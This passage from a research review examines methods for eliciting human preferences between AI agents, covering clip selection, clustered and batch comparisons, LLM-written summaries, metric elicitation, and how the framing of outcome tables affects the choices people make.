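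The similarity scores differ much more, but probably not only because of the groups. If the experts put 0.6 on one objective and 0.1 on each of the others, as they did in several worked examples, then five equal weights, which require no answers, would score 0.71. That is higher than the score from 50 single-pair answers. The fitting method is a likely cause. For single pairs, the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model, and at every sample size from 10 to 500 answers the inferred weights had a concentration index of 0.8, which is the value of a Gini index when one of five objectives gets all the weight. For groups, they used a method in which each answer rules out a region of possible weights. The experiment therefore changed both the question and the fitting method. Single pairs reached a similarity of 0.897, but only with 500 answers.

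The make-up of the groups also helped. All the trajectories in a group share the same weights (or, in the version in the paper's supplement, come from the same region of weights), and the two groups come from clearly different settings. A participant sees several cautious searches next to several hasty ones, which makes the difference easier to spot. Batches have the same advantage, but two finished agents may differ much less than two settings a researcher picked to be far apart.

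With a fixed amount of viewing, larger groups yield fewer answers, which may help explain why groups of five did worse than groups of two. Suppose viewers comparing a single pair of clips identify the better of two settings 60% of the time, average perfectly across clips in a group, and give scores that follow a bell curve. They would then identify the better setting about 64% of the time with groups of two and 71% with groups of five. A majority vote over 50 answers from single pairs, 25 from groups of two or 10 from groups of five would pick the better setting about 92% of the time in each case (counting a tie as half right). Under these assumptions, larger groups reduce the number of answers needed but not the viewing time. They do have an advantage when returns are lopsided, as in the jackpot example.

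The experiment doesn't establish that two is the best group size. After 20 trajectories, groups of five had a slightly higher similarity than groups of two (0.722 against 0.689), but after 40 their similarity was lower (0.682 against 0.793). Differences of this size look like noise.

In their mathematical analysis, the researchers assume that people pair the trajectories of the two groups one to one and prefer a group if it wins more than a set share of the pairs, such as two thirds, rather than comparing averages. This rule and the averaging rule can disagree. In the delivery game, agent A wins 80% of pairs, so someone who counts wins will usually choose A's batch if the batches are large, while someone who averages will usually choose B's. A researcher could find out which rule better describes participants by showing them two batches like these.

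### Clusters of similar behaviour

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a program that sorts clips of an agent in training into clusters of similar movement and draws the clusters as a circular chart. The user picks two clusters, watches their clips side by side and says which cluster is closer to the desired behaviour.

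Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning used both this interface and a standard single-pair one to teach a simulated one-legged robot to hop to the right. They gave feedback for 21 minutes with each. The instructions told them what to look for, so the researchers could count mistakes.

| | Single pairs | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences recorded per person | 204 | 381 |
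| Share of preferences that were wrong | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained agent | 648 | 1043 |

Participants gave 86.7% more preferences with clusters than with single pairs in the same time. Clusters also produced the better agent in seven of the ten cases, though the difference in average reward was not statistically significant. Participants rated clusters as more efficient and more useful, but found single pairs easier to use. Even the participant who trained the best agent with clusters called them more mentally demanding. Kompatscher's master's thesis of September 2024, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Faster Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported a 71.2% increase in preferences. The later figure of 86.7% matches the individual counts for the ten participants in the journal version of the paper.

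When a user compares a cluster of eight clips with a cluster of five, the program turns the single answer into eight preferences between individual clips, enough for each clip to appear at least once. Neither percentage therefore means that people answered more questions. If the larger cluster held four clips on average, 381 preferences would take about 95 answers, fewer than half as many as with single pairs. An earlier method, *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (2022), recorded every possible pair, which would be 40 for clusters of eight and five. Kompatscher and colleagues also tried this and found that the agents often got stuck at mediocre behaviour.

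Tests with simulated judges help separate the effect of showing groups from the effect of collecting more data. When an algorithm chose the comparisons, clusters produced agents that scored 41% higher on average than single pairs did, although this difference was not significant either. The clusters also supplied about three times as many preferences (1,209 against 400). When the number of preferences was equal, clusters did significantly worse than single pairs. A simulated judge who chose which clusters to compare did best in both tests, but made those choices using the clusters' true average reward, which no real user can see. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from collecting more preferences and choosing good comparisons.

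A cluster also differs from a batch. In the delivery game, the program would probably put A's successful episodes in one cluster and its crashes in another. A user could then report that nine parcels are better than eight and that eight are better than a crash, which single pairs would also show. The user would never have to decide whether 80 good episodes make up for 20 crashes. The interface also lets users remove outliers from a group before they answer. This makes sense for teaching a robot to hop, but people comparing batches need to judge the outliers too.

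Turning one answer into many preferences also works badly for batches. If someone prefers B's batch to A's, the program would record many pairs in which an episode of B beats an episode of A, although A delivers more parcels in 80% of those pairs. Kompatscher notes that outliers could in theory make group answers less accurate, and that more research is needed into when this happens. The ten experts made fewer errors with groups, but the groups they saw were designed to be fairly uniform.

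### Clips that an algorithm selects

Instead of showing whole groups, a researcher can have an algorithm pick the most telling moments. The standard method, HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, looks for moments when the agent's choice matters most. It relies on *Q-values*, which are an agent's estimates of the total reward that will follow if it takes a given action in a given state. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, used a version that scores each state $s$ by

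$$I(s)=Q(s,a_1)-Q(s,a_2),$$

where $a_1$ is the action with the highest Q-value and $a_2$ is the runner-up. Suppose the van in the delivery game approaches a busy junction, and the estimates are 8 parcels if it brakes and 2 if it drives on. The junction scores 6. On an empty road, where changing lanes makes almost no difference, the score is close to zero. The summary consists of the highest-scoring states with a few seconds of play on either side, so it would show mostly junctions.

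HIGHLIGHTS summarises one agent at a time, which causes trouble when people have to compare two. Two good agents may face the same critical moments and handle them in the same way, so their summaries look alike even if the agents differ everywhere else. Amitai and Amir designed another algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, to find the differences:

1. One agent plays, and at every state the program checks what the other agent would have done.
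2. When the two would act differently, the program lets the other agent take over for a few steps (5 or 10 in their experiments) and records where it ends up.
3. It then goes back to the point where they split and continues with the first agent.
4. It scores each split by how far apart the two end states are in value, using the sum of both agents' estimates, and keeps the five highest-scoring splits that don't overlap too much.
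5. It repeats the process with the agents' roles reversed.

In a test of both methods, 74 online workers watched pairs of agents play Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points, and the other two 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips struggled to identify the better player. People who saw DISAGREEMENTS clips did significantly better on all three pairs of agents ($p \le 0.018$ for each). DISAGREEMENTS shows both agents on the screen at once, while HIGHLIGHTS gives each its own video, so some of the improvement may come from the side-by-side view.

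A single clip can affect how people judge an agent. Some participants said they rejected the best Frogger agent because it seemed indecisive, apparently after seeing the frog jump back and forth between logs in one of its five clips. In a second experiment, 45 people watched agents drive on a simulated highway and answered which agent showed more of a certain trait. The HIGHLIGHTS clips could mislead them. One agent had learned to keep its distance from other vehicles, but all its clips happened to show it in the bottom lane, which the other agent had learned to prefer. The DISAGREEMENTS clips could also mislead people. Another agent had learned to keep a clear road ahead, but its lane happened to be empty in the clips, so it drove fast and seemed less careful about distance.

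People's confidence did not differ significantly between the two methods in either experiment, even though their accuracy did. Researchers therefore can't rely on low confidence ratings to detect when a set of clips has misled people.

Solomon and colleagues studied the related question of which example to show after an agent's policy has changed. They divided 280 participants into four groups. One group received only a text notice, and the system adopted the new policy automatically. The other three saw the old and new policies side by side and could reject the new one. One of these groups watched the policies on the board where they had just corrected the agent, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

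Seeing the board with the largest difference helped most when the new policy was worse on average. Participants in that group made the right choice 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the familiar board did so only 42.0% of the time, so they accepted most of the harmful updates. They did better only at judging whether a helpful update had improved play on that same board (89.8% right, against 77.7%). The final agents averaged 9.77 points in the largest-difference group, 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the group that received only a notice. Satisfaction with the three kinds of demonstration did not differ significantly, so asking people which one they liked would not have identified the most useful one.

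Some of the significance tests in this study look too favourable. The Mann-Whitney statistic for the largest-difference board against the familiar board is 24,771, but a comparison of 73 people with 62 people can't produce a value above 4,526. The researchers must have counted individual choices, up to five per person, as if they were independent. Choices by the same person usually resemble each other, so the test understates the uncertainty.

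Picking the board with the largest difference also requires a score, and Solomon and colleagues used the same score to decide which choices were correct. This suits a test of accuracy, but the board with the largest difference can favour the policy that is worse on average. If a new policy gains one point on each of 17 boards and loses ten on the eighteenth, it is better on average, but participants would see only the board where it loses.

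### Written summaries

Viewers of clips have to work out the agent's pattern of behaviour themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model do this instead. Their program runs the agent for 50 episodes, translates each observation and action into a short sentence, and asks GPT-4 Turbo to describe the agent's policy. Because the model's output varies, the program generates ten summaries and keeps the one that is fifth closest in meaning to the average of all ten. The researchers chose a middle-ranked summary because the most typical ones tended to be vague, and the least typical ones dwelt on details.

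One experiment compared text summaries with HIGHLIGHTS clips, using answers from 192 of the 200 people recruited. The agents moved around a small grid and had to find a key and unlock a door. One could see everything in front of it, another could see only nearby squares, and a third acted at random. Participants first watched two minutes of complete episodes by one agent and then rated both kinds of summary. Text received higher ratings on every measure, and 75.5% of participants thought it better for understanding the agent's behaviour.

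Each participant then received summaries as either text or clips, and for each summary tried to pick the matching agent from three short videos. Accuracy did not differ significantly between text and clips for any of the three agents, though people who read text were significantly more confident about the agent with limited vision. People clearly liked the text more, but the experiment gives no evidence that it helped them understand the agents better.

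Participants liked the text partly because it seemed to explain why the agents behaved as they did. One participant wrote that the agent appeared to turn at random corners in the video, and that the summary explained why. But the language model worked from a log of what the agent observed, did and earned, so any reasons in its summary are inferences, which participants can't tell apart from observations. This could affect their preferences, because people may forgive a mistake that comes with a sensible explanation.

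To check accuracy, Admoni and colleagues asked six graduate students in reinforcement learning to watch videos of the agents and write their own summaries. The model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points. The students accepted 82% of the model's points, with partial agreement counted as half. All three students who judged one agent rejected a statement that it often checked for walls on neighbouring squares. A rejected point isn't always false, since the students watched about two minutes of play and the model had 50 episodes. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, is several generations old, so current models may well make fewer mistakes.

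Text can state how often things happen, which a handful of clips can't. One summary put an agent's typical episode at 15 to 25 steps, and the true average was about 20. But a summary saying that an agent "occasionally crashes" could describe a crash rate of 2% or 20%. In a batch study, a researcher could require the model to give a count for every claim and then check the counts against the log. The wording would still matter, since "crashes in 20 of 100 episodes" and "completes 80 of 100 episodes without crashing" describe the same agent. Participants in this experiment never had to choose between two agents, so it doesn't show whether text and clips would lead to different preferences.

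### What selection does to a preference

Selected clips can help people find the better agent when the researcher has already defined "better". They are harder to use for asking people what they prefer, because the rule that selects the clips also determines what people base their preference on.

A safer version of agent A might crash in only 5 of its 100 episodes and deliver 9 parcels in each of the other 95. It would average 8.55 parcels, compared with 8 for agent B. An algorithm that looks for the five largest differences between the two agents may well pick the five crashes. The original A, which crashes 20 times, could produce the same kind of summary. In both cases participants would see five clips in which A crashes and B doesn't, and most would probably choose B. Their answers would show that they dislike crashes, but not whether they find a 5% crash rate acceptable in return for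 more parcels, because the clips don't show whether A crashes in 5% or 20% of episodes.

Random selection avoids this bias but is less informative. If a participant sees five random episodes from the original A's 100, there is a 32% chance that none contains a crash. Drawing a fresh sample for each participant means that, across the study, crashes appear about as often as they really happen. But each person still judges a very small batch, and the formal results imply high error rates for batches that small.

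Highlighting a feature can have a similar effect to selecting a clip. For *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people who had compared videos of a robot arm moving cans into bins. The interviews suggested that people overlook details that don't stand out and settle on criteria before they have seen enough. In response, the researchers built a labelling system that points out where a trajectory differs most from the average and links to the relevant video frames. They tested it on 42 people, each of whom judged 105 single pairs with either the new system or a conventional one.

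People who used the new system gave more consistent answers and reported noticing more relevant details. They took significantly longer but did not report a significantly higher mental load. The system also changed the order of the pairs and gave feedback on consistency, so the highlights may not be the only cause of these improvements. More consistent answers also aren't necessarily closer to what people want, since participants may be more consistent because the display keeps directing them to the same features.

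In the interviews, for example, participants said they would consider power use and contact force if they had the information, although neither is visible in a video. Adding a power reading could therefore change which trajectory they prefer. The reading makes their answers better informed if they already care about power use, but if they consider it only because it is on the screen, the researcher has partly created the preference. A researcher could show the reading to a random half of the participants, check whether the two groups' preferences differ, and then ask those who used the reading whether power use should count.

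A reasonable compromise for showing a batch is to group its episodes by outcome, show a randomly chosen clip from each group, and state how many episodes the group contains. The original A would get one clip of a nine-parcel episode labelled "80 of 100" and one clip of a crash labelled "20 of 100". B would get a single clip labelled "100 of 100". The clips show what each outcome looks like, and the labels add how common it is, which selected clips alone don't show. None of these experiments tested such a display, and it would work only if people gave the numbers enough weight when they also saw a vivid video of a crash.

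## Studies that ask people to choose between tables of outcomes

A table can show how often an agent crashes, which a handful of clips cannot. It also makes the task harder, because participants must decide how many extra parcels would make up for the crashes. The most developed method for finding such trade-offs is *metric elicitation*, which researchers designed for programs that sort cases into categories. Its first test with people concerned cancer diagnosis, not games.

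### How metric elicitation works

The method comes from *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019). The paper's example is a doctor who uses a *classifier*, a program that sorts cases into categories, to diagnose cancer. The classifier can find a cancer, correctly clear a healthy patient, miss a cancer or raise a false alarm. A table of these four results is called a *confusion matrix*. The doctor may know that one kind of error is worse than the other but not by how much, and people are often inaccurate when they score a single option. The method therefore asks only which of two confusion matrices the doctor prefers.

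In its simplest form, it assumes that the doctor ranks classifiers by a weighted sum,

$$\phi=a\,TN+(1-a)\,TP,$$

where $TP$ is the share of all patients whose cancer the classifier finds, $TN$ is the share who are healthy and whom it clears, and $a$ is a weight between 0 and 1. If $a=0.125$, a missed cancer is as bad as $0.875/0.125=7$ false alarms.

Many classifiers first estimate the probability of cancer and then apply a cut-off. For a doctor with $a=0.125$, the best cut-off is also 0.125, because at that probability the expected loss from clearing the patient, $0.125\times0.875$, equals the expected loss from raising the alarm, $0.875\times0.125$. Each weight has its own best cut-off, so a program can find a doctor's weight by finding the cut-off whose results the doctor likes most.

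As the cut-off rises from 0 to 1, the doctor's satisfaction climbs to a single peak and then falls, so the program can find the peak with a form of binary search. It asks the doctor to compare the results at neighbouring cut-offs among 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The answers show whether the peak is in the lower, middle or upper half of the range. The program keeps that half and repeats the procedure, so five rounds narrow the range to 1/32 of its original width.

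### The ten-person study

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, built the method into a website and tried it on ten people. The participants were 25 to 28 years old and all had at least some graduate education, but half had no knowledge of machine learning. Hiranandani (2021), a member of the team, gives a fuller account in the doctoral thesis *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*.

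The researchers trained a classifier on half of a set of 699 breast tumour records and computed its confusion matrices on the other half, at 10,001 cut-offs. Participants saw two matrices side by side, each as a flow chart and a bar chart, and chose one by pressing the button under it. All numbers were counts out of 100 patients. After some practice questions, participants worked through the search, which took five rounds to narrow the range for the weight to 0.05 or less. Hiranandani found that three questions per round were enough, so a participant needed to answer at most 15.

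Six of the ten participants treated a missed cancer as about as bad as six or seven false alarms. For two others the figure was about 2, and for the last two it was about 31. The figure of 31 is a rough estimate, because it comes from a weight of 0.031 with a remaining range of 0.016 to 0.047, which fits anything from 20 to 63 false alarms per missed cancer.

As a check on the results, the website then asked participants 15 more questions about randomly chosen pairs of matrices, without telling them that the search had ended. The recovered weights predicted 91% of answers on average. They predicted 73% for one person and at least 87% for the other nine, including 100% for three.

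Ali and colleagues point out that they had no baseline to compare these figures with, but we can work one out from how they drew the check questions. The random matrices came from a circular region in which found cancers and cleared patients vary equally, so in about half of the pairs one classifier is better on both counts. Someone who chose the better classifier in those pairs and chose at random in the rest would match any sensible set of weights about 75% of the time. A rule based only on missed cancers would agree with the ten recovered sets of weights on about 94% of such questions. The 91% therefore shows that participants answered consistently and cared mostly about missed cancers, but it is weak evidence that the search found each person's own trade-off. Check questions in which one classifier misses fewer cancers and the other raises fewer false alarms would have been a better test.

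The interviews afterwards give a stronger reason to ask for comparisons. Every participant said that a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They agreed that choosing between two matrices was easier than giving a figure. They also soon stopped using the bar charts, and some ended up comparing only the missed cancers and false alarms in the flow charts.

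### Finding the price of a crash

The same approach can find how many extra parcels per episode a person would want in return for one more percentage point of crashes. A researcher who writes the tables by hand can find this number with fewer questions, by setting the figures so that each answer halves the range of possible values.

Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, work out such questions for classifiers that may give several possible answers instead of one. In their example, one classifier always gives a single answer and is right 80% of the time. A more cautious one gives a correct single answer 65% of the time and a pair that includes the right answer another 20% of the time. The cautious classifier therefore has 15 points fewer correct single answers and 20 points more correct pairs, so the two are equally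 good if a correct pair is worth three quarters of a correct single answer. If the researcher already knows that a pair is worth between half and all of a single answer, a person's choice between the classifiers shows which side of three quarters their value lies on, which halves the range.

In the delivery game, every question can offer the same safe batch, which averages 8 parcels with no crashes. The risky batch has a 10% crash rate and a higher average, which changes from question to question. (Both averages include the episodes that end in a crash.) Suppose the researcher assumes that the price is between 0 and 0.32 parcels. The midpoint is 0.16, and ten points of crashes at that price cost 1.6 parcels, so the first risky batch averages 9.6. A participant whose true price is 0.213 would answer as follows:

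| Question | Average of the risky batch | Choice | Remaining range for the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 | Safe | 0.16 to 0.32 |
| 2 | 10.4 | Risky | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| 3 | 10.0 | Safe | 0.20 to 0.24 |
| 4 | 10.2 | Risky | 0.20 to 0.22 |
| 5 | 10.1 | Safe | 0.21 to 0.22 |

Five answers have cut the width of the range from 0.32 to 0.01. The researcher can now predict choices the participant never made. An agent that averages 8.55 parcels and crashes in 5% of episodes would score about $8.55-5\times0.215=7.5$, so this participant should prefer agent B, which averages 8 and never crashes.

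The search is quick because it never goes back, but this also means it can't correct a mistake. If the participant misreads the first question and chooses the risky batch, the search discards every trade-off value above 0.16. The participant will then choose the safe batch four times, and the search will end at 0.15 to 0.16. Someone who would accept no crashes at all would choose the safe batch every time and end at 0.31 to 0.32, which looks like a precise value but isn't one. A run of identical answers is therefore a warning sign, which the researcher can check by repeating an early question or offering a far more generous risky batch. Mistakes are more likely near the end of the search, where the options are almost equal, but they change the result less. Hiranandani noticed that participants took longer over such close pairs.

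The method also assumes that people trade one outcome against another at a constant rate. A person may mind an increase in crashes from 0% to 1% much more than an increase from 20% to 21%. Repeating the search with crash rates of 10% and 20% would show whether the trade-off changes. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to preferences described by a quadratic formula, but the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights. With seven metrics, a weighted sum has seven weights and a quadratic formula adds 28 more. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to quantities such as money and delay, which are closer to what a game study would measure, but tests this only on synthetic data.

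The invented numbers may also not match any real agent. A classifier's cut-off is easy to change, but few game agents have a setting that trades parcels for crashes. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) advise against showing people options that cannot be achieved, because this could bias their answers and create unrealistic expectations.

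### Choosing among policies that a simulator has tested

The alternative is to start with a fixed set of real or simulated policies and choose informative pairs from it. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, used 25 policies for deciding which COVID-19 patients should get a critical care bed. They simulated each policy on British data from 2020 and showed its results to online workers in a table. Each table summarised many simulated events under one policy, so the design is close to a batch comparison, but the policies were simple scoring rules for allocating hospital beds rather than AI agents in a game.

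The researchers kept the answers of 193 participants, each of whom chose between the options in 21 pairs. An algorithm picked ten of the pairs in response to earlier answers, and another ten were random. The program then recommended one policy based on each set of ten answers, and for the last question, the participant chose between the two recommendations. Among the 155 people who had a preference, 94 chose the policy based on the algorithm's questions and 61 chose the other.

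This shows that answers to well-chosen questions about tables can predict a later choice between tables better than answers to random ones, but not how carefully people read the tables. Each table had 14 outcomes, including survival rates for six age groups and each group's chance of getting a bed. Participants took 6.5 minutes on average to complete the whole questionnaire, so they spent an average of less than 19 seconds on each pair of tables, which contained 28 numbers. Many probably looked at a few rows and ignored the rest.

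### Do different ways of asking agree?

If people have a stable trade-off, different methods should recover roughly the same one. Chen, Boggess and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, collected the data needed to check this. They showed 100 online participants a map on which a robot had to reach a destination by a short route, avoid risk and collect packages. Each participant expressed the importance of these three goals in four ways:

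- by dividing 100% among them
- by rating each one on a scale
- by comparing their names in pairs
- by comparing routes, each of which was the best possible for one goal

The researchers converted each of the four sets of answers into weights, then merged them into a range for each goal. They do not report how closely the four sets agreed. Their planning method treats disagreement as uncertainty and searches for plans that suit the whole range.

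Participants then compared a route based on their own weights with an arbitrary one that did not fit them. They chose the route based on their weights 63% of the time overall (71%, 59% and 60% on the three maps). This is better than chance, but it doesn't show whether the four ways agreed, because many different weights could produce a better route than an arbitrary one.

Zintgraf and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence that the method of asking affects what people choose. Two traffic specialists from the city of Amsterdam looked for the best of 75 simulated traffic-control settings, which differed on 11 measures of delay and queue length. They arrived at the same setting when they ranked the options but at different settings when they compared them in pairs, so at least one of them chose differently depending on the method. Both preferred ranking because it made the options easier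 to compare. The change may have had other causes, since there were only two specialists and the sequence of options was different each time.

A batch study could measure agreement more usefully by checking whether two methods predict the same choices. Suppose one method estimates that a participant would give up 0.05 parcels to avoid each percentage point of crashes, and another estimates 0.21. Both predict that the participant will choose B over the original A, which has a lower average and more crashes. They disagree about the safer agent that averages 8.55 parcels with a 5% crash rate. That agent ties with B at 0.11 parcels per point, so the first method predicts that the participant will choose B and the second predicts the safer agent. The predictions differ only for pairs of agents that tie at a value between the two estimates.

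### Which numbers to put in the table

A metric belongs in the table if a realistic difference in it could change someone's choice. The researcher can look for such metrics by showing a few people complete episodes and asking what they liked and disliked. Ali and colleagues' participants wanted to know how a wrong diagnosis would affect a patient, and the researchers now recommend describing the financial and emotional effects. A game study could similarly explain whether a crash only ends the episode or also destroys the van.

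A table of outcomes probably needs more than the score, because two players can earn similar scores in very different ways. In *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games*, Sharma, Davidson and colleagues (2024) studied more than 100,000 games of Bleeding Edge, in which two teams of four fight each other and collect power cells. They described style of play on three scales: fight or flight, explore or exploit, and solo or group play. Scores showed no clear pattern on a map that placed players with similar fighting habits close together, or on one that did the same for exploring habits.

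The researchers also trained an AI agent to imitate human players. It played alone about 70% of the time. People playing one of the same characters did so about 44% of the time. Human players also varied in how readily they fought, whereas almost all the AI players tended to run away. The AI recordings lasted only a minute each, which may account for some of the difference. Nobody asked people which style they preferred, so the study suggests metrics that a batch table could include but doesn't show that they would affect a choice. (Research on people who have played alongside agents gives better evidence about that.)

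Sharma and colleagues first identified the moments when an action was possible, such as when an enemy was nearby, and then measured how often the player took it. This method is also useful because a simple count of fights would make an agent look peaceful if it met few enemies. Likewise, in the delivery game, the share of pedestrians the van slowed down for is more informative than the number of times it slowed down.

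In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, Yokota and Nakao (2025) asked 837 online workers to choose twenty times between two imaginary hiring models. Each question listed ten job applicants, with each applicant's actual outcome and each model's prediction. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to seven performance and fairness metrics. But the metrics overlap, as they acknowledge. If a model correctly picks out one more applicant who was hired, its accuracy and recall both rise, and usually its precision does too. A participant who wants fewer mistakes could therefore appear to value any of the three. Twenty answers are also few for separating seven weights.

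In the delivery game, a crashed van delivers nothing, so crashes also lower the mean number of parcels. Agent A averages 9 parcels in the episodes it finishes, but it crashes in 20% of episodes, which lowers its overall mean to 7.2. A participant who sees 7.2 next to a 20% crash rate may penalise A twice, once for the crashes and once for the parcels lost to them. Showing the mean for finished episodes instead separates the two measures.

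This changes what the trade-off rate between crashes and parcels includes. The participant in the worked example treated each crash as being as bad as losing about 21 parcels, in addition to the deliveries it prevented. If the table shows the mean for finished episodes, the rate must also include those deliveries, so for an agent that normally delivers 9 parcels it rises from about 0.21 to about 0.30 parcels per percentage point of crashes. A researcher who estimates the rate with one kind of mean and applies it to the other will misjudge every agent that crashes.

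Averages also don't show how much episodes differ. An agent that always delivers 8 parcels has the same mean as one that delivers 6 in half its episodes and 10 in the rest. Johnston and colleagues included a measure of spread, the *coefficient of variation* (the standard deviation divided by the mean), in their algorithm but left it out of the tables because they thought people would find it hard to interpret. Participants could still compare the figures for the six age groups. For game agents, a researcher can give the spread in plain terms, such as "between 6 and 10 parcels in 90 of 100 episodes", and add a line about the worst ten episodes.

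The table should also cover harm that the agent was not trained to avoid. The delivery agents earn reward only for parcels, so nothing in their training discourages them from scraping parked cars on the way. If the researcher takes the metrics only from the training reward, participants will never learn about the damage. A better procedure is to watch a random sample of episodes for side effects, count them in every episode and report the count even for agents that cause none. Suppose this turns up damage to parked cars. The table might then look like this:

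| In 100 episodes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Finished / crashed | 80 / 20 | 100 / 0 |
| Parcels in each finished episode | 9 | 8 |
| Episodes with damage to a parked car | 3 | 30 |

The first row already shows the worst cases, so a separate row for the worst ten episodes would count the crashes twice. With the last row added, choosing A is no longer obviously careless.

### How the display can change the choice

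Even when a table has the right metrics, presenting the same facts differently can change what people choose. Psychologists have studied this with lotteries, medical cases and household goods. The experiments described here did not involve game agents, so their figures show how large each effect can be, but the effects may differ in size in a batch study.

The table could report either how many episodes end in a crash or how many end safely, a difference in description called *framing*. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, discuss an experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues on two treatments for lung cancer. Of 100 patients who had surgery, 90 survived the treatment and 34 were alive after five years. Of 100 who had radiation, all survived the treatment and 22 were alive after five years. When the description gave the numbers who lived,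 18% of people chose radiation, compared with 44% when it gave the numbers who died. This 26-percentage-point shift is larger than framing usually produces. Anton Kühberger (1998), in *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions*, pooled 136 papers and found a small to moderate effect on average, with large differences between study designs.

Fewer people should therefore choose A when it is described by its 20 crashes than when it is described by its 80 safe episodes. Giving both numbers in the same row, as in the table above, avoids favouring one description. A researcher who has to use only one can show each version to a random half of the participants and report both results.

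The format of a number can also affect people's choices. Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. 41% refused when they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, but only 21% refused when they read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so. A count may make readers picture actual people being harmed in a way that a percentage does not. If the same happens with agents, a harm reported in "20 of 100 episodes" will put people off more than one reported in "20%" of episodes.

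The total that a count is taken from also affects how people judge it. Kimihiko Yamagishi (1997), in *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%*, found that people rated a cause of death as riskier when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100. Researchers should therefore convert results from batches of different sizes to the same total. They also have to decide what to count against, since Agent A crashes 20 times per 100 episodes but 2.8 times per 100 parcels. Similarly, Ali and colleagues' participants asked to see the share of cancers that each classifier found as well as the count per 100 patients. Hiranandani adds that rounding to 100 sometimes made two different matrices look identical, and recommends a larger total when the options are close.

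Researchers also choose whether participants see the agents together or one at a time. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Christopher Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for two second-hand dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $19 for the smaller dictionary and $27 for the larger one. People who saw only one offered $24 for the smaller and $20 for the larger. A torn cover is easy to judge alone, whereas few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. Hsee calls this ease of judgement *evaluability*.

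The number of parcels delivered is probably hard to judge on its own, like the number of entries in a dictionary, while crashes are easy to judge, like a torn cover. A side-by-side table shows that 9 parcels is better than 8, so it should help agent A. Someone who sees only A's results may not know whether 9 is good, but will certainly notice the 20 crashes. This matters when a study is meant to predict how players will feel about an agent, since most players will meet only one. Adding a reference value, such as the number of parcels a typical human player delivers, would make the parcel count easier to judge in either format.

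Finally, whether people read how often a rare event happens or find out by watching can affect their choices. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered people a choice between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points. Agent A's record similarly has a good result 80% of the time and nothing otherwise. Of the people who read the probabilities, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 88% of those who learned about the options by pressing buttons and seeing one result at a time. Psychologists call this difference the *description–experience gap*.

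Much of the gap arises because people stop looking too early and miss the rare event, as viewers of a few random clips can. Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Ralph Hertwig (2018) analysed more than 70,000 choices in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* and found that small samples were the largest cause, but that some of the gap remained even when sampling error had almost disappeared. People shown a perfectly representative set of clips may therefore still answer differently from people shown a table.

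People in these experiments saw results as numbers on a screen. A video of a crash is more vivid and could push people's choices in the other direction. A batch study could test this by showing one group the table and another group every episode it summarises, using batches small enough to watch in full. If the two groups choose differently, the table is the better guide to what people would choose when they know the odds, and the episodes are probably the better guide to how they would react to playing with the agent.

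## Experiments on question wording, displayed scores and training

Two participants who see the same table and clips can interpret "Which do you prefer?" differently. It might mean which agent earned more, made better decisions or ended in a better position, or which one they would put to work. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a paper on teaching robots from people's judgements, gives this ambiguity as a reason to drop the single overall question. Its annotators compare two complete recordings on several qualities, such as speed and safety, and can add qualities of their own. Most researchers keep the single question and assume they know how participants interpret it. A few have tested that assumption and tried to get participants to interpret the question as intended by changing the wording, displaying numbers or training them.

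### Three formulas for one preference

Three of these meanings have formulas. They use two quantities from reinforcement learning. $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that the best possible play would earn, on average, from state $s$ onwards. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same total if the agent first takes action $a$ and plays perfectly afterwards. For a clip that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_n$, with action $a_t$ and reward $r_t$ at step $t$, the formulas are

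$$\text{partial return}=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t,$$

$$\text{regret}=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

$$\text{change in expected return}=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t+V^*(s_n)-V^*(s_0).$$

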